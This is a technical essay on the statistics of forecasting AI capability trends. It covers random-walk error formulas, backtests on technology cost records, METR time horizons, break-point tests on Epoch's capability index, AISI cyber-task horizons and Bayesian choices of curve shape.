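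The forecast's error has two parts. The τ future shocks accumulate, with a total variance of τK². The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Future shocks are independent of past ones, so

variance of the forecast = K² · (τ + τ²/m).

At first, the shocks cause most of the error, and the typical error grows with the square root of τ. The two parts are equal when τ = m, where the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that, most of the error comes from misestimating the drift, and the typical error grows roughly in proportion to τ.

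### A test on 53 technologies

The history of AI is too short to test this formula, but cost records for other technologies go back further. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used yearly costs or prices, mostly from a database built at the Santa Fe Institute. They began with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. Many of these series had only 15 or 20 values.

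They then backtested the random walk. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and K from the five most recent yearly changes, forecast every later year in the record, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. Some technologies are far more volatile than others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the estimated K, which allowed them to pool the results. With K itself estimated from m changes, the expected square of this scaled error is

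(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

For m = 5, the first factor is 2, so having to estimate the volatility from five changes doubles the expected squared error.

The forecasts overlap heavily, so one unusual year affects many of them, but ordinary significance tests would treat them as independent. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated thousands of data sets with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, ran the same backtest on each, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

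The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. They changed the shock to v(t) + θ·v(t−1), so that a fraction θ of each surprise carries over into the next year. With θ = 0.63, the errors matched the predictions at nearly every forecast length, and their distribution was consistent with the predicted t distribution (p-values of 0.16 to 0.21).

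Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the forecast errors, so the agreement in the errors' overall size proves little. The fact that one value worked for 20 forecast lengths is more impressive. Averaging the autocorrelations estimated from the individual technologies gave only 0.25, a value the test rejected. They concede that the true value probably differs between technologies and that they can't tell whether their statistical model is correctly specified.

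Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices, which fell about 10% a year, to estimate the chance that a panel would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their estimate was about 5%. Without the correction for autocorrelation, the same formula gives just over 1%.

The test supports starting from the latest value, at least for costs. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gave better forecasts on average than a regression on time, especially over short periods. Errors also kept falling as they lengthened the history, m, from 4 to 16, roughly as expected if the underlying rate of progress stays constant.

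But Farmer and Lafond chose the technologies with hindsight, dropping 13 of the original 66 because their full records showed no significant improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster with only part of each record couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. Even among the 53 they kept, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than predicted. AI capability series have a similar selection problem, since people are most likely to extrapolate a measure that has already risen quickly.

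Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, volatility rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement, with an R² of 0.87. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost falling by more than half each year on average. A time horizon that doubles every 152 days grows about twice as fast as that on a logarithmic scale, so AI forecasts apply the method to faster improvement than it was tested on, and errors were largest at the fast end of the tested range.

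### Using an input instead of the date

Some forecasters plot AI capability against training compute instead of release date, hoping that capability tracks compute more closely than time. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the equivalent idea for costs using experience curves, which assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They backtested these curves on 51 of the same technologies, after removing one with no production data and one whose production hadn't grown.

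If X is the yearly change in the logarithm of cumulative production, the forecast variance becomes

σ² · (τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)).

When production grows at a constant rate, the second term reduces to τ²/m, the same as for a forecast based on time. Irregular past growth makes the term smaller, just as widely spaced points give a regression a more precise slope. But cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out irregularities, so experience curves forecast only slightly better than time trends. The two methods' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

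Even that slight advantage depended partly on information a real forecaster wouldn't have, because Lafond and colleagues gave the experience curve the true future production. Forecasting capability from training compute likewise requires a forecast of compute. If compute has grown smoothly, it will also be hard to tell from past data whether capability depends on compute or on something else that rose alongside it.

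The errors were again compatible with the predicted distribution, this time with an autocorrelation of 0.19. Other ways of choosing the autocorrelation gave values of about 0.4 that varied with the length of the history. Lafond and colleagues took this as a sign that the statistical model was not quite right. They also warn that their sample is probably biased because the technologies came from published examples of experience curves.

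### Measurement error mixed with real change

Applying the random walk directly to METR's six values gives an implausibly wide forecast. If we account for uneven release dates by letting the variance of a shock grow with the number of days between models, K is about 1.4 doublings for one year. The 95% interval two years after Opus 4.5 then extends by a factor of about 140 in each direction, compared with 3 for the regression.

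The reason is that the random walk treats every difference between successive models as real and permanent. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, the measured horizon doubled in 51 days, and from o3 to Claude Opus 4 it fell by a sixth in 36 days. Measurement error can explain most of this. The changes differ from steady growth by 0.1 to 0.7 doublings, which is no more than expected from METR's intervals. They also alternate between too small and too large, as measurement error would cause them to, because overestimating one model's horizon makes the step up to it too large and the next step too small. Five changes are weak evidence of a pattern, but this alternation is the opposite of the persistence that Farmer and Lafond found in costs.

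A better description would include both kinds of error. If each measurement has an independent error with variance σ², a forecast drawn through the first and last values has a variance of

K² · (τ + τ²/m) + σ² · ((1 + τ/m)² + (τ/m)²).

An error in the last value matters more than one in the first because it affects the starting level as well as the slope. With so few AI models, the data can't separate K from σ well, so the regression interval is probably too narrow and the pure random walk's is too wide. A forecaster has to judge how much of the scatter will persist.

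### From two measurements to a date

When a forecaster uses a trend to predict the date it will reach some level, an error in a horizon causes an error in that date. An illustration, not meant as a forecast, uses a target of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, and a straight line through GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 on the logarithmic chart.

The two horizons are 6.51 doublings and 986 days apart, so the horizon on the line doubles every 151 days. Growing from 320 minutes to 167 hours takes another 4.97 doublings, or 752 days, so the line reaches 167 hours in December 2027. The table shows how that date changes when one horizon moves to an end of METR's 95% interval and everything else stays the same. The last column does the same for the line fitted to all six models.

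| Horizon changed | Line through two models | Line fitted to six models |
|---|---|---|
| None | December 2027 | January 2028 |
| GPT-4, 1.6 minutes | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| GPT-4, 6.9 minutes | April 2028 | July 2028 |
| Opus 4.5, 729 minutes | March 2027 | September 2027 |
| Opus 4.5, 170 minutes | September 2028 | April 2028 |

When the line is fitted to only GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, GPT-4's interval moves the date by eight months and Opus 4.5's moves it by eighteen. An error of one doubling in Opus 4.5's horizon changes the level predicted for December 2027 by 1.76 doublings, while the same error in GPT-4's changes it by 0.76. When the line is fitted to six models, an error in GPT-4's horizon matters more than the same error in Opus 4.5's, because the other four models are near Opus 4.5 and GPT-4 is still the only early one.

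METR's measurements share part of their error, which moving one horizon at a time ignores. The two-model line would reach the target in April 2028 if both horizons were at the low ends of their intervals, and in June 2027 if both were at the high ends. That ten-month range is narrower than the one from Opus 4.5 alone, because an error common to both models shifts the line without tilting it much. If the errors were independent, combining them would give a range of roughly March 2027 to October 2028.

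### What these intervals leave out

All of these dates assume straight-line growth on a logarithmic scale. A prediction interval based on that assumption covers random scatter and parameter uncertainty (doubt about the line's level and slope). It leaves out shape uncertainty (doubt about whether a straight line is the right curve).

For the six models, the shape of the fitted curve affects the forecast more than either horizon does. The straight line reaches the target of 167 hours in January 2028, and adding a squared term moves that date forward to March 2027. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours fits almost as well as the line but never reaches the target. No adjustment to the line's slope would make the interval include that possibility.

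METR doesn't fit a logistic trend to its chart, partly because the estimated ceiling would be so unstable. That instability is also a reason to expect the true uncertainty to be wider than any band around the exponential trend.

Forecasters in other fields have the same problem. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, explains that people usually calculate intervals as if their best-fitting statistical model were correct, and that these intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts are often less accurate than the fit to past data suggests. According to R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, intervals from time-series models generally account only for random error and omit uncertainty about the parameters, the choice of statistical model, and whether the process that produced the past data will continue. The random walk with drift is one of the few cases where a simple formula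 can also account for uncertainty about the parameters.

Free Range Statistics (2016) reports a study in which forecast intervals meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time did so only 71% to 87% of the time, mainly because they ignored uncertainty about building and choosing the statistical model. We can't apply those percentages to AI forecasts, which usually rest on fewer observations and extend further ahead relative to their data. Farmer and Lafond could correct their intervals because they had thousands of past forecast errors to compare them with. A forecaster with one series of time horizons has only a few, mostly from the same two or three years.

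## Telling a change of pace from noise

The intervals around a straight line assume that the pace of growth never changed. It is defensible to start the fit either early or recently, but both choices have drawbacks. If the pace changed, an early start averages the old pace with the new one. A recent start avoids this but leaves few AI models to fit, so a run of lucky measurements can look like a new trend.

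### Doubling times by starting year

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting years on both its original and new task suites. The table gives 95% intervals where METR reported them.

| Start of the fit | Original suite | New suite | Frontier models in the new fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 14, three of them with old values |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 11 |
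| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 9 |

On the original suite, the intervals for the fits starting in 2019 and 2023 overlap heavily, so those two fits alone give little reason to think the pace changed. The new suite's interval for the 2023 start ends just below the original suite's interval for the 2019 start, but that comparison mixes two sets of tasks. The intervals reflect how much the doubling time might change with different tasks, but not the chance that the companies happened to release unusually good or bad models near the ends of the series.

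The 2023 and 2024 fits use the same AI models except for two versions of GPT-4, from March and November 2023, which account for the whole difference between 131 days and 89 days. On the new suite, the two versions have almost the same horizon, which looks like eight months without progress. On the original suite, their horizons were 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, an increase of more than half. Whether growth stalled in 2023 before speeding up depends partly on which tasks METR used to test these two models.

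Starting the fit even later doesn't keep shortening the estimated doubling time. A fit to the five models from 2025 in METR's table gave a doubling time of 118 days, with an interval of 76 to 257 days that includes all three of the new suite's estimates.

The correction of March 2026 slightly weakens the case for a speed-up, because METR lowered recent horizons more than earlier ones. If the correction grew steadily from zero for the first models of 2024 to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, it would lengthen the 89-day figure to about 93 days, a small change compared with the gap between 89 and 196. METR's later results file covers 26 AI models up to April 2026. Dror Poleg's website Old/New uses it to give doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, so the new models roughly cancelled out the effect of the correction.

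### One line or two

To test for a change of pace, analysts compare a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break:

y = a + b·x + c·max(0, x − d).

The date of the break is d. The last term is zero before d, so the slope changes from b to b + c at the break, and a positive c means growth sped up. The analyst tries many values of d, fits the other three parameters each time, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

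The two joined lines always fit at least as well as the single line, so analysts add a penalty for the two extra parameters, c and d. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k,

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k·ln n, a heavier penalty once there are eight or more points. In both cases, the lower value wins.

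Even a fixed break date can produce a false alarm. Suppose twelve AI models come out two months apart, the true time horizon doubles every five months throughout, and measurements scatter around that trend by 0.34 doublings, as METR's six values do. An analyst fits one line to the first six models and another to the last six. Scatter alone makes one half look at least 50% faster than the other in about 17% of such series, and at least twice as fast in about 3%.

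Choosing the date of a break after looking at the data makes false alarms more common. Suppose an analyst has twelve evenly spaced, noisy measurements of a straight-line trend, and reports a break when c is so far from zero that chance would produce it only 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate is 5% if the analyst fixes one date in advance. If the analyst tries every date, the rate rises to as much as 23%, according to a geometric formula by the statistician Harold Hotelling. To bring it back to 5%, the analyst needs a threshold that chance would cross at a fixed date in only about one in 120 series.

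To measure false alarms, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores for AI models whose capability rose at a constant rate, then ran their own break detector on them. The detector estimates when the break occurred and raises an alarm if the slope after that date is steep enough relative to the slope before it. It raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. In simulations where the rate of progress doubled, the detector usually raised an alarm within two or three months. Ho and colleagues recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further evidence.

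The test also assumes that any change was sudden. Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations might be more gradual, in which case the estimated break date may not match any event.

### The 2024 break in Epoch's index

On real data, Ho and colleagues' detector placed a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 units a year after it. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the factor of two they had set as their threshold.

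A later analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, applied a break test to the public version of the index. It covered 149 AI models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and kept the 17 that had the highest score when they came out. Epoch tried 5,000 break dates, leaving out the earliest and latest tenths of the period, and got the best fit at April 8, 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. Epoch's headline figure is a 90% acceleration, although those two slopes give 85%.

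Adding the break lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. These values imply that the break removed about 42% of the squared error left by the single line. By Hotelling's formula, which allows for the search over dates, about 4% of straight-line series of that length would produce a break at least as strong by chance. The result narrowly passes the usual 5% threshold, but the calculation assumes independent errors. Chance breaks are more common if one model's lead carries over to its successors, or if several models benefit from the same easy benchmark.

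Epoch checked the result by redrawing the data at random 2,000 times, with repeats allowed. The two lines had the lower AIC in 90% of these samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. This shows that the break doesn't depend on one or two models. It is weaker evidence against a chance break, because every sample reuses the same measurements and therefore the same errors. The same method gave these 90% intervals:

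| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 6 | 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 13 | 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Date of the break | March 17, 2023 | August 19, 2024 |

The interval for the date of the change of pace begins three days after the release of GPT-4. Over almost a year, the best score on the index rose only from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. By late May, Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached 132.3. A long lull followed by a quick recovery would look much like a permanent increase in pace if the data ended soon afterwards.

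But the index rose by about 15 points a year for the next year and a half, which is too long to be a recovery from one slow year. Growth seems to have continued at about the same rate since then. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, which Lee reported, is 16 points above GPT-5's score thirteen months earlier, or about 15 points a year. Two models give only a rough rate, but it shows no sign of a return to 8 points a year or of another doubling.

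Epoch AI's first analysis compared the two-line fit only with a single line, not with a smooth upward curve. Its April 2026 follow-up compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. For each shape, Epoch fitted the early data, predicted later results, then added one observation and repeated. The main test used forecasts up to six months ahead. Epoch also repeated the comparison with the best score interpolated for every day, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

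On three of the measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch could conclude that progress had sped up but could not tell how fast it now was.

### Testing the break on later models

The safest way to check a break chosen with hindsight is to use data that arrived after someone proposed it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* suggested in March 2025 that growth in METR's series might have accelerated in 2024, and METR has measured newer AI models since. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, the suggestion relied on only six data points, and METR's January 2026 update confirmed it. However, the update re-measured many of the same models, so only those released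 after March 2025 provide a fresh test.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last model in the original paper, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite. The table projects that horizon forward using doubling times of seven months (the old pace) and four months (the proposed pace).

| AI model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 h 26 min | 4 h 44 min | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
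| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 h 5 min | 7 h 10 min | about 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |

The forecasts at the slower, seven-month pace fall below both intervals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is uncertain too, and starting from the top of its interval, 106 minutes, would raise those forecasts to 4 hours 18 minutes and 5 hours 27 minutes, just inside both intervals. So if the old pace continued, METR must have badly underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and overestimated the latest model's by about as much. A faster pace is more likely, though errors that large are possible, especially so close to the limit of what the task suite can measure.

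### Did reasoning models cause it?

Reasoning training is the most obvious candidate for a real change, and it would also explain why the acceleration doesn't appear in every measure. A single straight line was the best fit for Epoch AI's fourth measure, which comes from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows an AI model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent training at such conditions, whereas its other measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones during training. It adds that WeirdML includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change of pace.

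The timing fits less well, because OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the index. Another LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, makes the same objection about time horizons. It dates the faster trend to around February or March 2024 and finds several models without built-in reasoning already on it. Epoch's break test on METR's data dated the break to October 2024 and found an acceleration of only 40%. These dates differ so much for roughly the same series that it is hard to rule a cause in or out based on a gap of a few months.

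The method can also date a change too early. If reasoning models arrived with a sudden jump and then improved faster, two joined lines can't reproduce the jump, so the steeper line has to start sooner to reach the higher level. The shift equals the size of the jump divided by the difference between the slopes. With Epoch's slopes, a jump of three points would move the estimated break from September 2024 back to April 2024.

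The scores in Epoch's table support about half of such a jump. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 4.1 points above the previous best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, from late May. The old pace would have added 2.5 points in that time, which leaves 1.6 for reasoning. But Gemini 1.5 Pro wasn't a reasoning model, and it had beaten GPT-4o, released eleven days earlier, by four points, so something other than reasoning probably contributed, even if only luck with the benchmarks. Epoch also points out that companies began using more computation to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them at about the same time, so splitting models into reasoning and non-reasoning can't separate these causes.

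A real change of pace can be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and can no longer expand so quickly. Ge and colleagues' two-part curve contained a similar idea.

### Did the measurement change instead?

The break could also come from the tasks. METR's horizon estimates for the earliest models depend on very short tasks, while those for later models depend mainly on longer software problems that differ in much more than length. The choice of tasks clearly affects the trend, but starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 shortened the doubling time by about a third on both the old and new task suites, so the new tasks didn't create that difference.

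Epoch's index also relies on different benchmarks at different times. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. Models that do well on them could then get index scores that are too high, which would make the recent part of the curve too steep.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects more broadly that people design benchmarks in response to the AI models of the day. The accelerations in the index and in time horizons might therefore have a shared cause in how they are measured, rather than confirming each other. The two do overlap in subject matter, and companies train heavily on the kinds of work they both test, which is a good reason not to count them as two independent results. But the objection doesn't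 explain why the speed-up came in 2024, unless people changed how they designed benchmarks at about that time.

Human time is an uneven measure of task difficulty, which offers a more specific explanation, though only for METR's series. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty. Outside that range, their difficulty scale is nearly linear in the logarithm of time. On the original suite, the best AI model's horizon was inside that range from GPT-4 in March 2023 until the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, which reached 30 minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore have produced much of the rapid growth of 2024.

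The flat stretch may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but probably not all of it. If it explained all of it, the doubling time should have returned to about seven months once horizons passed 30 minutes. The five models of 2025, all with horizons of an hour or more, gave a doubling time of 118 days, which is longer than the 89 days since 2024 but much shorter than 196 days. An estimate from only five models has a wide margin of error, though. The flat stretch can't explain the break in Epoch's index at all, because that index doesn't use human time.

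### Other kinds of work

If AI progress in general sped up in 2024, the change should appear in other series too. In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and a record of Tesla's driving software. Most of the benchmarks reported only overall scores, so METR often had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on average in its own suite.

| Kind of work | Approximate doubling time |
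|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | similar, from a much lower level |
| Driving (Tesla) | 20 months |

METR's doubling time of roughly four months since 2024 falls in the middle of the range for intellectual work, so its tasks weren't an outlier. None of the series grew more slowly than an exponential, and some grew slightly faster. Driving improved far more slowly, but it is measured differently (by how long the software goes between failures) and uses a different kind of AI.

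This comparison is better evidence that growth was fast than that it had accelerated. METR calculated each doubling time as an average over the range of task lengths the benchmark covers, and many of the series include little data from before 2024. The results for one programming benchmark start with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and leave out Claude 3 Opus, which would plausibly have done much better. A set of mathematics results that lacked some early-2024 models showed steeper growth than a more complete set. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, which would favour fast-growing series.

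### A newer speed-up that nobody can yet confirm

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. In November 2025, it estimated that this length, or time horizon, doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that two models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted.

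The revision of the doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months was large for three months of extra data. If the first estimate had covered twelve months, it would have included 1.5 doublings. The newest models would then have had to add another 1.7 doublings in the last three months to bring the fifteen-month average down to 4.7 months per doubling. Strong new models could do that, but a later starting date or a different selection of models would have a similar effect.

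AISI checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend didn't depend on any single model, but all the models were tested on the same small set of long tasks. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and few of the six have timed human attempts.

Mythos Preview completed all six tasks every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also completed the sixth when AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI keeps the limit to compare old and new models, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. Because these models almost never failed the longest tasks, the data give little indication of how far above the trend they are.

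Better tasks wouldn't fully solve the problem, because both models came out in the same month. Two such models can show a jump in capability, but measuring a slope requires models from different dates. Later results would stay about the same distance above the old trend if the jump was a one-off, but would keep moving further above it if the pace had changed. In May, AISI said that it was unclear which had happened. In a later post on open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download), AISI describes the April results as some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen since it began testing.

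AISI also fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons from o1-preview onwards. The horizons doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it, so one exceptional model at the end of the series barely changes the estimate. If the pace did change again in April 2026, a fit starting in late 2024 would show it only after several more releases.

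## What prior assumptions contribute when data are few

When data can't settle the shape of a curve, part of the forecast has to come from somewhere else. Bayesian fitting makes that part explicit. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability for every combination of parameter values before seeing the data. Each probability is then multiplied by the likelihood, which is how probable the data would be if those values were true. Dividing the products by their total, so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior:

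posterior = prior · likelihood / total.

Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of an S-curve from five noisy points before its inflection point. The true ceiling and growth rate were both 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. Their prior treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally probable, and likewise every growth rate between 0 and 4. They repeated the experiment 500 times with fresh noise, and the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88. When they fixed the growth rate at its true value, the average was 1.04. They concluded that knowing more about the process gives better estimates.

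The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that knowing the growth rate improved the average of 500 estimates but did not make a typical estimate more accurate. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.14 when the growth rate was unknown and 0.19 when it was known. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, was 0.18 when the rate was unknown and 0.19 when it was known.

The prior was centred on 1, the true ceiling, so an analyst who ignored the data and reported the middle of the prior would have been exactly right every time. The data were also weak, because at the three earliest points the true curve was no higher than the noise. A true ceiling of 0.5 or 1.8 would have made a better test, because the estimate could have reached it only by learning from the data.

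### Comparing the posterior with the prior

If the posterior for a parameter looks like its prior, the data have added nothing. With METR's six values, this can be true of some ceilings and not of others. The log-likelihoods in the earlier table of logistic fits can be converted into relative likelihoods. If a ceiling lowers the log-likelihood by 0.7, the data are e^(−0.7), or about half, as probable as with no ceiling. The table below uses these relative likelihoods to update the priors of two invented forecasters. One gives all six possibilities the same prior probability, and the other strongly suspects a ceiling of 20 hours.

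| Ceiling | Relative likelihood | Even prior | Posterior | Prior favouring 20 hours | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 17% | 26% | 12% | 20% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.99 | 17% | 26% | 12% | 20% |
| 100 hours | 0.90 | 17% | 24% | 12% | 18% |
| 20 hours | 0.50 | 17% | 13% | 40% | 34% |
| 10 hours | 0.22 | 17% | 6% | 12% | 5% |
| 8 hours | 0.17 | 17% | 4% | 12% | 3% |

Both forecasters learn that a ceiling of 8 or 10 hours is unlikely. Neither learns much about whether there is a ceiling at 100 hours or none at all, because the data change those odds by a factor of only 1.1. The second forecaster still thinks 20 hours the most probable answer. (A full Bayesian fit would average over the growth rate and starting level, whereas these likelihoods use the best-fitting values.)

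When a model has several parameters, there are too many combinations of values to list, so analysts use simulation. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026), which forecasts how a new technology spreads, draws many sets of parameter values from the prior and simulates a noisy sales curve from each. It then updates the probabilities of those values as sales figures arrive. The curves simulated before any data arrive show what the prior alone predicts.

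### Four shapes, one set of results

Moss's joint item-response analysis in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a Bayesian fit of this kind. Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon; a quadratic, which bends upwards; a power law, which can bend either way; and an S-curve with a ceiling. The four shapes had predictive scores within about six points of each other. The table gives the average date at which each shape reaches two levels of the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals.

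| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings. That takes almost four years on the straight line, with a doubling every 4.3 months, and about two years on the quadratic. The choice between these two shapes moves the one-month date by 10 months and the 125-year date by 31 months, which is more than the full width of the straight line's interval.

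Moss writes that "your priors rule here" when choosing the curve's shape. The power law could have bent downwards, but the posterior favoured an upward bend, so the data did have some influence. However, this fit used only METR's newer task suite, where the flat start between the two versions of GPT-4 makes later growth look like acceleration.

Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so any date the fit produced would have come from Moss's own assumption. Moss did not refit the curves with different priors, and expected that doing so would change little because there was so much data. That expectation is reasonable for the difficulty of the tasks, which thousands of runs help to estimate, but less so for the bend in the trend, because those runs come from only about 15 AI models.

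After refitting the shapes with METR's older models included, Moss still preferred to leave those models out because they add a kink to the trend. This preference is also a prior assumption, and it makes sense if AI models before 2023 improved through a different process. A forecaster who thinks the same process has been at work since GPT-2 should keep the older models and expect a straighter trend.

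### What an 80% horizon means

Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long depends on the definition of 80% success. A "typical" 80% horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. A "marginal" one is the length at which the model completes 80% of randomly picked tasks of that length.

Suppose half the tasks of a given length are two log-odds units easier than average and half are two units harder. A model with an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty then completes 97% of the easier half and 35% of the harder half, or 66% overall. Its marginal 80% horizon, the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks, must therefore be shorter than its 80% horizon for tasks of average difficulty. The two horizons are equal at 50%, where the gain on easier tasks cancels the loss on harder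 ones.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of less than a minute. METR had published a figure of about 15 minutes, which Moss took to be a typical horizon. METR's staff replied that it was closer to a marginal one. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so variation in task difficulty already flattens the curve. Moss accepted that METR's figure wasn't a typical horizon but doubted that it was a marginal one either.

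A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian version, and its marginal 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. This implied that METR's figures were too low, whereas Moss's analysis had implied that they were far too high. The statistician suggested that the results differed because Moss had treated every mismatch between a task's length and its difficulty for AI models as real variation in difficulty. Many of the lengths are researchers' estimates, and errors in those estimates also produce mismatches. The statistician calculated the horizons using only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

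Moss thought that modelling the errors in human times would help only a little, because METR's public data give one time per task. Even then, Moss expected 80% horizons to depend mostly on the prior. Moss also estimated that the choice of horizon definition shifts forecast dates by about a year, but with a straight-line trend, switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

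### Dates from a hyperbola

In 2025, after METR had measured GPT-5, users of the forum LessWrong argued over whether METR's time horizons followed a hyperbolic trend. One user fitted curves of the form y₀/(1 − t/S)^m to the horizons and found much smaller squared errors than for an exponential. Another checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both on the horizons. When both curves were fitted the same way, the exponential had the smaller error, whether measured on the horizons or on their logarithms, and the first user accepted the correction.

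The original fit also shows how a prior can determine a date. The error kept shrinking as the exponent m rose to 40. A hyperbola with a large m and a distant S is almost an exponential, so the shrinking error was already a hint that an exponential fitted better. The user still capped m at 3, because similar exponents in physics are usually close to 1 and because unlimited horizons seemed likely to follow soon after a one-month horizon. Under that cap, S fell in November 2025 for m = 1, May 2026 for m = 2 and November 2026 for m = 3. Allowing m = 5 would have moved S to December 2027.

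A later post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, compared the exponential and the hyperbola using Akaike weights, which turn differences in AIC into shares that add up to 1. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential got 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45. The post also proposed measuring the longest tasks on which an AI model is still more reliable than the people METR tested, and on that measure the hyperbola got 0.99.

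Much of the second result follows from how the post defines the measure. Suppose the log-odds of success on a task of length t are a − b·ln t for an AI model and A − B·ln t for people. The two lines cross where

ln t = (a − A)/(b − B).

In METR's data, people's success falls more slowly with task length than AI models' success does, so b is larger than B. If the models' slopes approach the human slope, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the measure goes to infinity. This is a good reason to expect a hyperbola, or something even steeper, if the slopes really are converging.

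The evidence for convergence is weak. Release date explains only about 30% of the variation in the slopes, and Barry's tests on METR's data suggested that fitting a separate slope for each AI model adds more noise than information. The hyperbola puts AI models ahead of METR's human testers at every task length by September 2026, but extending the trend in the slopes gives about 2029. The human slope is also doubtful, because METR thinks its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The fitted human curve gives the testers a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks, and assuming 80% instead moves the hyperbola's date to April 2027. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and warns that the comparison is quite sensitive to such choices.

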